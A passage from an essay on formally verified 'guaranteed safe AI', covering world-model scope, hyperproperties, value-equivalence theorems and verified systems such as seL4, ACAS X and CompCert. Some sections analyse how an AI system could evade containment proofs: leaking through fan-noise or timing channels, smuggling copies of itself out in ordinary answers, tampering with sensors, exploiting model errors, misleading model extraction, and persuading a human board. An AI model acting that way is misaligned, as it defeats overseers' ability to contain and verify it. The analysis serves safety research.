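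Researchers have begun to extend contracts between components to such ranges. In *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026), the probabilities in each component are unknown parameters that can take any value in a region, and a contract has to hold for every value in that region. A guarantee about the combined system then covers all the values that the components' regions have in common. The necessary tools are still being developed. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that ARIA's programme published in May 2026, lists the move from ordinary probabilistic models to imprecise ones among the advances the programme hopes to make.

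### Secrets

Information flow causes the most trouble because it involves comparing possible histories. An inspector can decide whether a tank overflowed from the record of what happened, but to decide whether a program leaked a secret, the inspector also has to ask what an observer would have seen if the secret had been different.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains the difference in terms of sets. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable histories, and a system satisfies it if all the system's histories belong to the set. Removing histories from a system that satisfies a trace property therefore can't make it violate the property. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, each one a set of histories. Whether a given history is acceptable can then depend on which others are possible, so removing histories can cause a violation. Clarkson and Schneider credit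 the computer scientist John McLean with first formalising security policies in this way. One such policy is generalised noninterference. In McLean's version, for any two histories the system must also have a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the publicly visible events of the other. A system that has the first two histories but lacks the third violates the policy.

Their simplest example is a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing determining which. Its output may be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A second program always outputs the secret bit. The first program could have produced the same output each time, but the second always reveals the secret. If the first program is the model and the second is the real system, the model is a sound over-approximation, but the proof that it keeps the secret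 does not apply to the real system.

Mantel (2001) already called it well known that the usual ways of adding detail to a design preserve "never" and "always eventually" properties but not, in general, information-flow properties. McIver and Morgan deny that this is a paradox, since the usual methods do not preserve a program's speed either. Every method of abstraction preserves only some properties, so a modeller has to choose one that preserves those in the specification.

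There are several remedies, but each has a drawback. Mantel proposes ways of adding detail that keep secrets safe, but they restrict how engineers can develop a design. Another option is to require secrecy from every possible implementation of the model, but this can cause false alarms. Murray and Lowe point out in *On Refinement−Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions* that the check may compare two behaviours from different implementations, even though no single system could show both.

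A modeller can also choose a stricter specification. Under *observational determinism*, any two histories that start out looking alike to an outsider must continue to look alike. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing histories never breaks this property. Two histories are enough to refute it, so a verifier can check it as an ordinary "never" property of two copies of the system running side by side. If the system has 2²⁰ states, the pair has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

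*Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence* (2016) deals with specifications about what an observer knows. For these, the cone has to start from the variables the observer sees as well as those the specification mentions, because anything the observer sees may be a clue. The modeller can leave out an observed variable only after showing that it adds nothing, for instance because the observer could work it out from the others.

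One of Skalse's examples of specifications that might need little detail is "the AI will never communicate outside this trusted channel". On the narrower reading, this means that the AI system never sends a message through any other port. Clarkson and Schneider classify a similar policy, that a program never writes to the network after reading a file, as a trace property. If such a property is proved for a sound over-approximation of the system, it also holds for the system itself, so on this reading Skalse's claim that such models can leave out most of the world is correct.

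On the broad reading, nobody outside can learn anything from the system except through the channel. Suppose the computer has a fan that people in the next room can hear. To avoid describing the cooling system, the modeller lets the fan run at any speed at any time. The model then includes every real history, but in the model the sound of the fan reveals nothing, because its speed is unrelated to what the system computes. In the real computer, the fan speeds up when the processor works harder, so an AI system could send a message by alternating between hard and easy calculations, and the proof would not rule this out.

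The main way to leave out a quantity's causes is to let the quantity vary freely, but here that hides the leak. Requiring observational determinism would expose it, because two histories could look the same at first and then differ in the sound of the fan. The proof would fail until somebody modelled the cooling system or fixed the fan at one speed. The same would be true of the computer's power use, response times and anything else an outsider could measure. Ammann's requirement of a unique answer applies the same idea to the output itself.

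The other two examples can also be read in two ways. "The AI will never copy itself to an external computer" is a "never" property if it means that the system's files never appear on another machine. If it also rules out hiding the files in the details of ordinary answers, a few bits at a time, it becomes a question about information. "The AI will never tamper with this sensor" is a "never" property if it forbids particular commands or physical contact. If it means that the system may affect the reading only by changing what the sensor measures, the verifier has to compare the actual reading with what the sensor would otherwise have shown.

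Good theorems support Skalse on the narrow readings. But an AI system trying to get a message out will use any route those readings leave open, so developers who fear that will want the broad reading. They would then need to know every physical effect of the computer that anyone outside could observe. Those effects are still a small part of the world, but a model of ports and messages leaves them out entirely.

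## How the model grows with the property being proved

The guarantee "the AI will never communicate outside this trusted channel" requires a model of the computer's fan if it is read broadly, but not if it is read narrowly. The AI system and its surroundings are the same under both readings, so the difference comes only from how the guarantee is interpreted. The size of the model also depends on how long the guarantee has to last, how small a risk it allows, which outputs it covers and how strong an adversary it assumes.

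### What the specification mentions

A specification that holds in every possible world needs no world model, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts such specifications at the top of its scale of rigour. Most specifications refer to something in the world, and a small change of wording can greatly increase how much the model must include. To prove that a delivery robot never exceeds two metres a second, an engineer needs a model of its motors and the slopes it drives on. To prove that it never touches a person, the engineer must also model where people are and how fast they move. Proving that it never injures a person also requires modelling how hard a knock different bodies can take and whether someone who jumps aside might fall. If the specification is that the robot never makes anyone worse off, the model must also include economic effects, such as a courier losing their job to the robot.

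An engineer can sometimes use a simpler model by proving a slightly different property from the one people want. A robot that never touches anyone cannot injure anyone by hitting them, so a rule against touching serves most of the purpose of a rule against injury, and proving it doesn't require a model of bones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests looking for "conservative" specifications of this kind, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. They also forbid some harmless actions, so this robot could not steady a customer who stumbles on the doorstep.

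### How long the guarantee lasts

A guarantee that covers a longer period needs a larger model because more distant things have time to reach the system. If nothing approaches a self-driving car faster than 60 metres a second, a proof about the next three seconds can leave out everything more than 180 metres away. A proof about the next minute has to allow for everything within 3.6 kilometres, an area 400 times as large. A proof about the next hour also has to allow for changes in the weather, and one about the next ten years for changes in traffic laws.

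The model also has to be more reliable, since every further step is another chance for it to be wrong. A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a formula for this. Suppose the guarantee covers *n* steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most *e* at each step. If the verifier has proved a policy (a rule for choosing actions) safe in the model, the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

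(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 0.0001, this is about 0.90 over 1,000 steps and 0.37 over 10,000. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in 17 minutes and 10,000 in less than three hours. To keep the figure at 0.99 for a year, its developers would need an *e* of about three in ten billion.

The chance of getting through *n* steps without an error is a product of *n* chances, each one the chance of no error at that step given that none has occurred so far. The formula therefore holds only if *e* limits the risk of an error at the next step after every possible error-free run. Independent errors meet this condition, but in general it is not enough to limit the risk at each step considered separately. A fault that strikes exactly once, at a random point in 10,000 steps, has a 0.0001 chance of striking at any given step. It is certain to strike during the run, but the formula would give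 a 37% chance of avoiding it. Without the condition, developers can only add up the risks, which gives a probability of at least 1 − *ne* of finishing without an error. For *e* = 0.0001, this lower bound is 0.90 at 1,000 steps and zero at 10,000.

An AI system that seeks out the model's mistakes, as Skalse's chess program might, also breaks the condition. It steers towards states where an *e* estimated from ordinary steps may not hold.

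The formula is pessimistic in other respects, because it counts every error as a possible violation and many errors are harmless. Modellers can also lower *e* by widening the ranges in the model so that fewer real events fall outside them, though the verifier will then reject more plans. Or they can reduce *n* by verifying the system again for each short period.

### How small a risk the guarantee allows

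A model can leave out a rare hazard if its probability is small enough relative to the accepted risk. If the accepted risk is one in a thousand, the omitted hazards must have a combined probability below one in a thousand, unless someone can show that they are harmless. If the accepted risk is one in a million, the model must also include rarer hazards. How many it must add depends on how quickly probability falls from one hazard to the next rarer one.

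Suppose the likeliest hazard has a probability of one in ten and each later one is ten times rarer than the last. The model must then include three hazards to guarantee a risk of at most one in a thousand, and six for one in a million. If the probabilities fall more slowly, with the *k*-th likeliest hazard having a probability of 0.01/*k*², it must include about ten hazards for one in a thousand and about 10,000 for one in a million. A sealed machine may resemble the first case, but a city street, where people keep meeting hazards that nobody has written down, is probably closer to the second.

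Redundancy can help, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that if two components each fail at most once in *n* uses, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in *n*² uses. If a car's camera and laser scanner each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million. The engineer wouldn't need to explain why either sensor fails, but would need to know what could make both fail at once. Thick fog can do this, so the model has to include fog and anything else that affects both sensors.

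### Which outputs and adversaries the proof covers

The size of the model depends less on how many outputs an AI system can produce than on how many ways those outputs can affect the world. A system that sets a dam's gates to one of eight positions each day has 2,097,152 possible plans for a week, but one model of water flow covers them all. If the system also issues flood warnings to the public, the model has to include how people respond, such as whether they leave by the road that is about to flood.

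A verifier that checks each plan separately can work with an unfinished model. For example, the modeller can leave the effects of flood warnings unspecified if the verifier rejects every plan that includes one. This rules out some useful plans, but the guarantee remains sound.

An adversary makes probabilities less useful. Three independent sensors that each fail once in a thousand uses will all fail together once in a billion, but someone who can jam them can make all three fail together whenever they choose. The modeller has to replace the failure rates with a description of what the attacker can do. This description can be short even for a strong attacker, since "may send any message" is simpler than an account of how attackers usually behave. The model grows mainly when the attacker gains another way to affect the system, such as touching the machine or talking to its operator. When the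 AI system itself may be the adversary, its means of attack include every output it has.

### The 2024 paper's examples, from small models to large

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches eight applications, some nearly practical when it was published and others far more ambitious. The table lists them roughly by how much of the world their models include, not in the paper's order.

| Application | What the world model describes |
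|---|---|
| Translating code into another programming language | Limits on the program's inputs, and what an attacker can do |
| Replacing old software with bug-free versions | The function that the old code was meant to perform |
| Managing a computing centre | The shared machines, the separation between customers and the secured hardware |
| Driving | A stated set of traffic scenarios, with other road users, weather and time of day |
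| Helping in the home | Layouts of homes, household tasks and the robot's limits |
| Screening DNA and similar molecules | How the structure of a molecule relates to disease |
| Medical diagnosis | The human body, and outside causes of disease |
| Stabilising the climate | The climate, and how it responds to different interventions |

For code translation, the specification is that the new program behaves the same as the old one and has none of the security flaws on a stated list. The model can leave out the people who use the program and what they use it for. The specification for replacing old software, by contrast, includes the code's *intended* function. Where the code differs from the intention, somebody has to find out what a programmer wanted, perhaps decades ago.

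A car shares the road with people whose behaviour nobody controls. The paper proposes proving the full rulebook only within the stated scenarios. Outside them, a backup system has to satisfy a smaller core of safety rules, under weaker assumptions about the surroundings. This is a sensible way to handle situations outside the model, because a rule such as "slow down and stop clear of other vehicles" needs much less information than the rules about who goes first at a junction.

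In the entry for household robots, the specification requires that no harm come to humans, but the world model covers only homes, tasks and the robot. A verifier could not use that model to decide how hot a drink may be before it scalds a child. The entry is only a sketch, and a full design would presumably include something about the human body, which would move the entry down the table.

Medical diagnosis has a stronger need for a model of the body because its specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments. Ammann's argument that bounds can replace exact predictions is therefore of little help. A narrower rule, such as "never recommend more than the maximum dose for the patient's weight", would need little more than a table of doses.

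The climate example is demanding in nearly every respect. The specification covers the stability of the climate and the health of the ecosystem, the effects last for decades, and the AI system proposes interventions that nobody has tried, so past records are not enough to determine what they would do. A climate model covers more of the world than a model of the body, though it isn't necessarily harder to build. The specification that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is not among the eight, but it would need a very detailed model and would come even lower in the table.

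### One hazard under three specifications

Laboratories can order DNA or make it on a machine, and someone could use such a machine to produce a dangerous virus. People in the dispute have discussed at least three specifications for preventing this, which require vastly different models.

Andrew Dickson asks for a whole-body simulation because he takes the specification to be that a sequence will not harm people. He adds that a sequence might do harm in more than one way, so even a perfect model of viral infection would not be enough. A commenter objected that this was a far stronger claim than supporters had made, because they had proposed to check narrower questions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions one such narrow question, whether synthesisers provably cannot make "certain pathogens". But its worked example would reject anything that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals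 or other harmful substances, and accept the sequences that benefit people. Dickson's reading of the goal fits that example, even if an exact simulation is not the only way to reach it.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replaces the question of harm with whether a virus could enter a human cell. She argues that a virus cannot infect anyone if none of its proteins can help it enter a cell. The model then has to cover only pairs of proteins, one from the virus and one from the surface of a human cell, each pair within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If, for illustration, a virus had ten proteins and human cells had 5,000 kinds on their surfaces, this would take 50,000 small models instead of one enormous one.

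Ammann's test is a conservative specification, since many things that can enter a cell do no damage there, so it would block some gene therapies. To recover the useful sequences, she suggests preparing an antibody against each suspect protein and refusing only the sequences for which nobody can find one. She also proposes monitoring the environment for the threats and making the antibodies where patients receive care, and she accepts that all this is beyond present abilities. The screen would be less strict, but the guarantee would change from preventing anyone from making a suspect protein to having a treatment ready. The model would then have to grow again to cover whether the antibodies work and reach people in time.

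Even the strict form of the cell-entry test no longer guarantees that a sequence is harmless. It does not cover toxins or crop and livestock diseases. It also depends on a complete list of the proteins on human cells, including any that only a few people have.

A biosafety board could draw up Omohundro's whitelist. The synthesiser compares each request with the list, perhaps by checking the board's digital signature, so the proof has to cover only the comparison, the cryptography and the synthesiser's resistance to tampering. Omohundro points out that committees already have to approve dangerous laboratory work, while anyone can buy a synthesiser without such controls for a few thousand dollars.

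This specification guarantees only that the machine will make no sequence outside the list. That the listed sequences are safe is an environment assumption, and the board has to get it right. Researchers would also have to wait for approval of each new sequence, however harmless. A list of banned sequences would need an equally small model and would hardly slow research, but it would not protect against an unlisted pathogen.

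In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to be proposing that synthesisers verify that DNA is safe for humans, and objected that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" as well as quantum chemistry. Omohundro replied that they had never meant the synthesiser to judge safety, only to enforce the whitelist. That answers the objection for the whitelist, but not for the broad specification in the 2024 paper. The objection also has some force against Ammann's test, because whether two proteins interact is a question of chemistry, and a single missed interaction could let a dangerous sequence through.

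Hatfield-Dodds's more general complaint, that a world model only moves the problem, applies well to the whitelist, which makes the board responsible for the biology instead of the machine. The move is still worth making because a board can spend months on one sequence and refuse it if in doubt, and the machine will enforce that decision even if the AI system requesting the DNA knows far more biology than the board. The weak point is then that the AI system may be able to persuade the board.

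### How the set of adequate models shrinks

AI researchers also study the world models that AI agents use to choose their actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Some theorems make this claim precise.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask when two models are interchangeable for a given purpose. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding good results. To plan, the agent gives each possible state of the world a score, and uses its model to predict the score of the next state. Let *v* be a scoring function, *π* a policy, *r* the immediate reward and *γ* a number below 1 that discounts the future. From a state *s*, the prediction is

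*T*π[*v*](*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + *γv*(*S*′)],

where the policy chooses the action *A* and the model determines the probabilities of the next state *S*′. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of scoring functions if they give the same prediction for every policy, function and state. For example, one model may forecast a 30% chance of rain and a 10% chance of snow, and another the reverse. If every scoring function treats rain and snow alike, the models are equivalent, although at least one of them is wrong about the weather.

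As the policies and functions multiply, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. Grimm and colleagues show how fast this happens. With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions, the set of adequate models has a dimension of at most

|*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mk*).

The dimension is the number of independent ways a model can differ from reality and still be adequate. For ten states and four actions, there are up to 300 such ways with two policies and five functions, up to 200 with four policies and five functions, and none with four policies and ten functions.

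In a safety proof, a wider range of outputs means more policies, and a specification that mentions more things means more functions. A longer guarantee can also add functions, because a verifier calculating the risk over *n* steps needs the risk with one step left, then with two, and so on. The formula multiplies the number of policies by the number of functions, so an AI system with broad outputs and a broad, long-lasting specification quickly uses up the modeller's freedom. This supports the critics on general-purpose systems. For a dam controller, both numbers may be small compared with the number of states, and the modeller keeps nearly all the freedom that Skalse describes.

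Value equivalence is also stricter than necessary for safety. It requires equal predictions, but a safety proof can use a model that overstates every risk, as long as the total stays under the limit.

Grimm and colleagues also prove that when a modeller can choose only from a limited family of models, the one that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even though another model in the family is. Trying to predict everything can therefore make a model worse at its task. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the same criticism of classical methods, which may model irrelevant aspects of the environment because they ignore how the model will be used. Grimm and colleagues think the value equivalence principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind.

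### What capable agents must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove how accurate a model of its environment an agent must contain if it is good at reaching goals. Their result applies to environments with finitely many states, where the agent sees the whole state, every state can be reached from every other and the rules never change. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in order, and their number is the goal's depth. The agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible.

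The proof extracts a model from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with a probability that an experimenter wants to know. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals, that the door opens at most *k* times in 100 pulls or that it opens more than *k* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so if its choice changes when *k* is around 70, the probability must be about 0.7. By repeating this for every action and state, the experimenter can recover each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

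√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when *n* is 11 and about 0.024 when *n* is 1,001. Agents that can reach longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. Even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

Short-sighted agents don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve with its first action, even if an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. An agent that gets a single pull on one of two levers needs to know only which is more likely to work.

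They also tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between two sequences, and that the error then shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n*. But the results for partly hidden environments require goals stated in terms of the real states. If the goals mention only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Similarly, the specification "the gauge never reads above 10" needs a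 smaller model than "the water never rises above 10 metres", but it does not limit the water level if the gauge sticks.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any real agent is competent everywhere. They prove that for any failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal agent that considers only the present state fails more often than that on some long goal. They therefore test an agent's model one transition at a time. With *n* = 50, *δ* = 0.01 and *P* = 0.5, their limit on the error is about 0.013, compared with 0.10 from the earlier formula. They observe that success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, and that an agent can succeed while being completely wrong about dynamics that don't affect its task.

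This is good evidence that useful models can be patchy, but it is less reassuring about safety. An agent can buy the right product without knowing what else its clicks set off, and the specification may concern those side effects. The test also cannot discover unknown facts, because it takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent against it.

### From agents to verifiers

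These theorems do not establish Greenblatt's claim that a world model must be about as capable as the AI system. Even if a long-horizon agent must contain an accurate model, it doesn't follow that its verifier must too, because unlike the agent, which has to act, the verifier can refuse to approve an action.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that aren't told which of several possible environments they are in. Two environments are *control-equivalent* if the same actions are nearly optimal in both, for every goal and state. An agent can treat such environments as one. But if two environments require incompatible actions at a point the agent must pass through, and the agent is nearly optimal in both, its memory at that point must differ between them. A verifier in the same position doesn't need to distinguish the environments to be sound,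 because it can reject the plan in both.

How much a verifier must establish about the world depends on how many safe plans it has to approve. Suppose a delivery robot has one chance in 10,000 of an accident on each trip, independently of the others, and people accept a 1% risk for a whole plan. Plans of up to 100 trips meet the limit. A verifier that approves exactly those plans must place the risk per trip between about 0.0000995 and 0.0001005, because a figure outside that range would give a different maximum number of trips. A verifier that approves at most 20 trips needs to establish only that the risk per trip is below about 0.0005, five times the true figure. It is just as sound, but it allows only a fifth as many trips per plan.

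If an AI system and its verifier together reach long goals nearly as well as possible, the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to the pair, but it doesn't determine which of them has the accurate model. The AI system may have it and use it to find plans so clearly safe that the verifier needs only a rough model to approve them. Greenblatt's argument still holds where no such plans exist, for example when safe and flawed code differ by one character and the code comes without a proof.

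*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The theorem gives this argument a mathematical basis, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the world model from an agent and using it to make the agent safer. They present this as a response to the worry that agents will outpace people's ability to model complex environments.

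A verifier could not simply adopt the extracted model, though. The limit on the model's error holds only if the agent's failure rate is as low as people believe, and checking that rate means comparing the agent with the best possible one, which requires knowledge of the environment. An agent could also mislead the experimenter by deliberately choosing the less likely goal. The model may also fail when the environment changes, as it would in the climate example. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to changed environments requires causal knowledge that an agent doesn't need for pursuing many goals in a fixed one.

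The extracted model is weakest on rare events. For *P* = 0.001, with *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,001, the error can be as large as 0.0015, more than the probability itself. So an agent can be competent at goals with a thousand parts even if its choices are consistent with a one-in-a-thousand event being impossible. For a guarantee of one in a million, the model has to include events a thousand times rarer than the one-in-a-thousand event.

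## What verified systems left out, and what followed

Skalse's best evidence for partial models is that engineers already rely on them. Several verified systems have been in use for years or have faced determined attackers, so we can check their models against what happened.

### A kernel and its published assumptions

An operating system's kernel controls the processor, the memory and what every other program can access. In 2009 researchers in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. According to the seL4 developers, later security proofs show that no program can read or write data without authority, and that programs stay isolated from one another if the system is configured properly. The proofs also rule out common mistakes such as buffer overflows, but the developers warn that users may expect behaviour that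 the proofs do not cover.

The model contains the kernel's code, the rules of C and a simplified processor. It lets other programs do anything the processor permits, so the developers did not have to model a single application. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the environment assumptions:

| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM chips) are correct | A programming mistake |
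| The hardware works as the model predicts | Tampering, overheating or a faulty chip |
| Code that manages the processor's caches is correct and does not affect the kernel's behaviour | A mistake in that code |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state | A mistake in that code |
| Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs | A condition that the developers overlooked |
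| Other devices do not write directly to memory, or do so only where they should | A faulty driver for a disk or network card |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets can leak (confidentiality proof only) | Differences in timing |

The developers write of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The confidentiality proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers also acknowledge that the proof checker does not force them to list every necessary condition on memory, so readers have to trust that they did. This is a small instance of the qualification problem.

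The developers think these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof. Even so, listing them makes the kernel far easier to trust, because a sceptic can read about 1,500 lines of unproved code and examine a few claims about hardware instead of reviewing the whole kernel.

DARPA, a US military research agency, tested seL4 against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One of the vehicles was Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. At the start, a red team (hackers employed by the programme) could take control of it without much trouble. Engineers then rebuilt the critical software, using seL4 to keep its parts separate. In 2015 the red team started with control of the part of the computer that ran the camera, but could not reach the flight-critical systems in the six weeks it had.

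The HACMS trial is strong evidence that partial models can work. The hackers needed to break the isolation between programs that the proof guaranteed, and it held even though the model did not describe who they were or what they knew. But this isolation does not stop someone from jamming the helicopter's radio or sending it false navigation signals.

### Advice to pilots

ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers used a probabilistic model of flight to compute the best advice for each situation and stored it in large tables. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins checked the tables against a separate model without probabilities.

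The property was that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, and that the pilot follows the advice within a set delay and accelerates at no less than a set rate. The model leaves out weather, engines and air traffic control.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. If the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft reaches that rate about three seconds later, after gaining 39 feet. It needs about two and a half more seconds to climb the remaining 61 feet of a 100-foot vertical separation. If the aircraft will be within 500 feet of each other in less than ten and a half seconds, the advice may come too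 late.

Jeannin and colleagues proved which positions and speeds make each piece of advice safe, then compared the results with the ACAS X tables. They found cases in which ACAS X gave advice that could lead to a near-collision in the model. Their model was simpler than the one used to design ACAS X, but it was enough to find real faults in the system. An optimiser that weighs outcomes by probability may accept a bad result in a situation assigned a low probability, whereas a proof must cover that situation like any other. Some advice that looks unsafe is acceptable because the system can correct it a moment later, so they extended the proof to allow for later advice.

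The assumption that pilots follow the system's instructions is harder to defend than the geometry. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. Both carried TCAS, the system that ACAS X is meant to replace. TCAS issued instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend, which would have separated them, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. A proof that assumes compliance would not have covered this crash, even though the proof would have been valid.

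### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, only a few systems were important enough to justify the effort of a proof. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

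The proofs started from fuzz tests, which run parts of a library on many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Rocq, an independent proof checker, confirmed the proofs. The work took a few weeks, and Claude wrote about a billion lines of Rocq for it, as Keles notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

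The model describes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor under a simplified version of Linux. The theorem does not cover the same library on an ARM phone or in a multithreaded server, nor does it cover any function that the fuzz test never calls.

The bound on input size still leaves more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, too many to test exhaustively. But the exact bound can matter a great deal. One bug Claude found, in an image decoder, took about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger, according to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. With a bound of 32 MB, Claude could have produced a valid proof about a library that still contained this bug. The actual proof doesn't exclude a similar fault at 65 MB either.

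Claude also patched bugs during the work, so some of the proofs apply only to the corrected code, not to older copies still in use. Anthropic published specifications for programs it could not prove correct, which lets users see where the guarantee stops.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof by Google DeepMind that covers more than the absence of crashes. It shows that a compiled version of the encryption library in the messaging app Signal matches its specification. AI agents wrote definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the way Linux runs programs. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines specifying and checking the cryptography, and 5.3 million lines connecting it to the compiled code. They flagged about one percent of the codebase for people to review.

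The proof does not fully support Tom's Hardware's conclusion that Signal is safe. It does not cover spyware that reads the phone's screen or a user who adds the wrong person to a group chat. It also depends on the definitions of the processor and operating system. If an agent defines an instruction incorrectly, the proof checker will accept later steps that rely on the mistake.

### Bugs in proved distributed systems and compilers

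A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. The proofs for IronFleet and Verdi were meant to show that clients see the copies as one up-to-date store, and Chapar's that no client sees an effect without its cause. All three proofs relied on assumptions about the network, the operating system and the verification tools.

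In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications or tests of what clients were promised. The researchers also searched specifically for protocol bugs, which are common in mature unverified systems, and found none.

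Most of the faults were ordinary. Verdi's shim was written as if a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash the server. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate could overwrite newer data, and a lost update might never reach a server's clients. IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once, which a user might expect. Two faults in IronFleet's verification tools could let incorrect programs pass as proved.

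The shims, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what the proofs assumed to be correct. This is encouraging because people know where to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for these parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They caution that they concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere, and that three systems are a small sample.

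Jones (2017), in the mailing-list discussion *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected to the study's comparison of verified systems with ordinary unverified ones. He wanted to know which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The study does not answer that question, but it does show that the part the proofs covered had no bugs, which is what a partial model is supposed to achieve.

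Tests of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, gave a similar result on a larger scale. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

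One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found wrong-code bugs in its unproved parts. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor also omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject a number that was too large, and it did. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the more striking result, that CompCert's middle stages had none of the bugs that the same tests found in the middle stages of every other compiler.

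CompCert's guarantee also applies only when the compiler produces output. According to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, after CompCert's developers added a new integer type, testing with Csmith later found cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. These failures did not produce wrong code, but they left the programmer without a compiled program.

### A Wi-Fi standard and faulty memory

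WPA2 was the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks for more than a decade. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that attackers could nevertheless decrypt some of the traffic. The encryption is secure only if a certain counter never repeats under the same key, but a device could reinstall a key it was already using and reset the counter. As Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out, this did not contradict either proved property, since the key stayed secret and the identities were genuine. The proof's model covered how the two sides agreed on a key but not how a device installed it.

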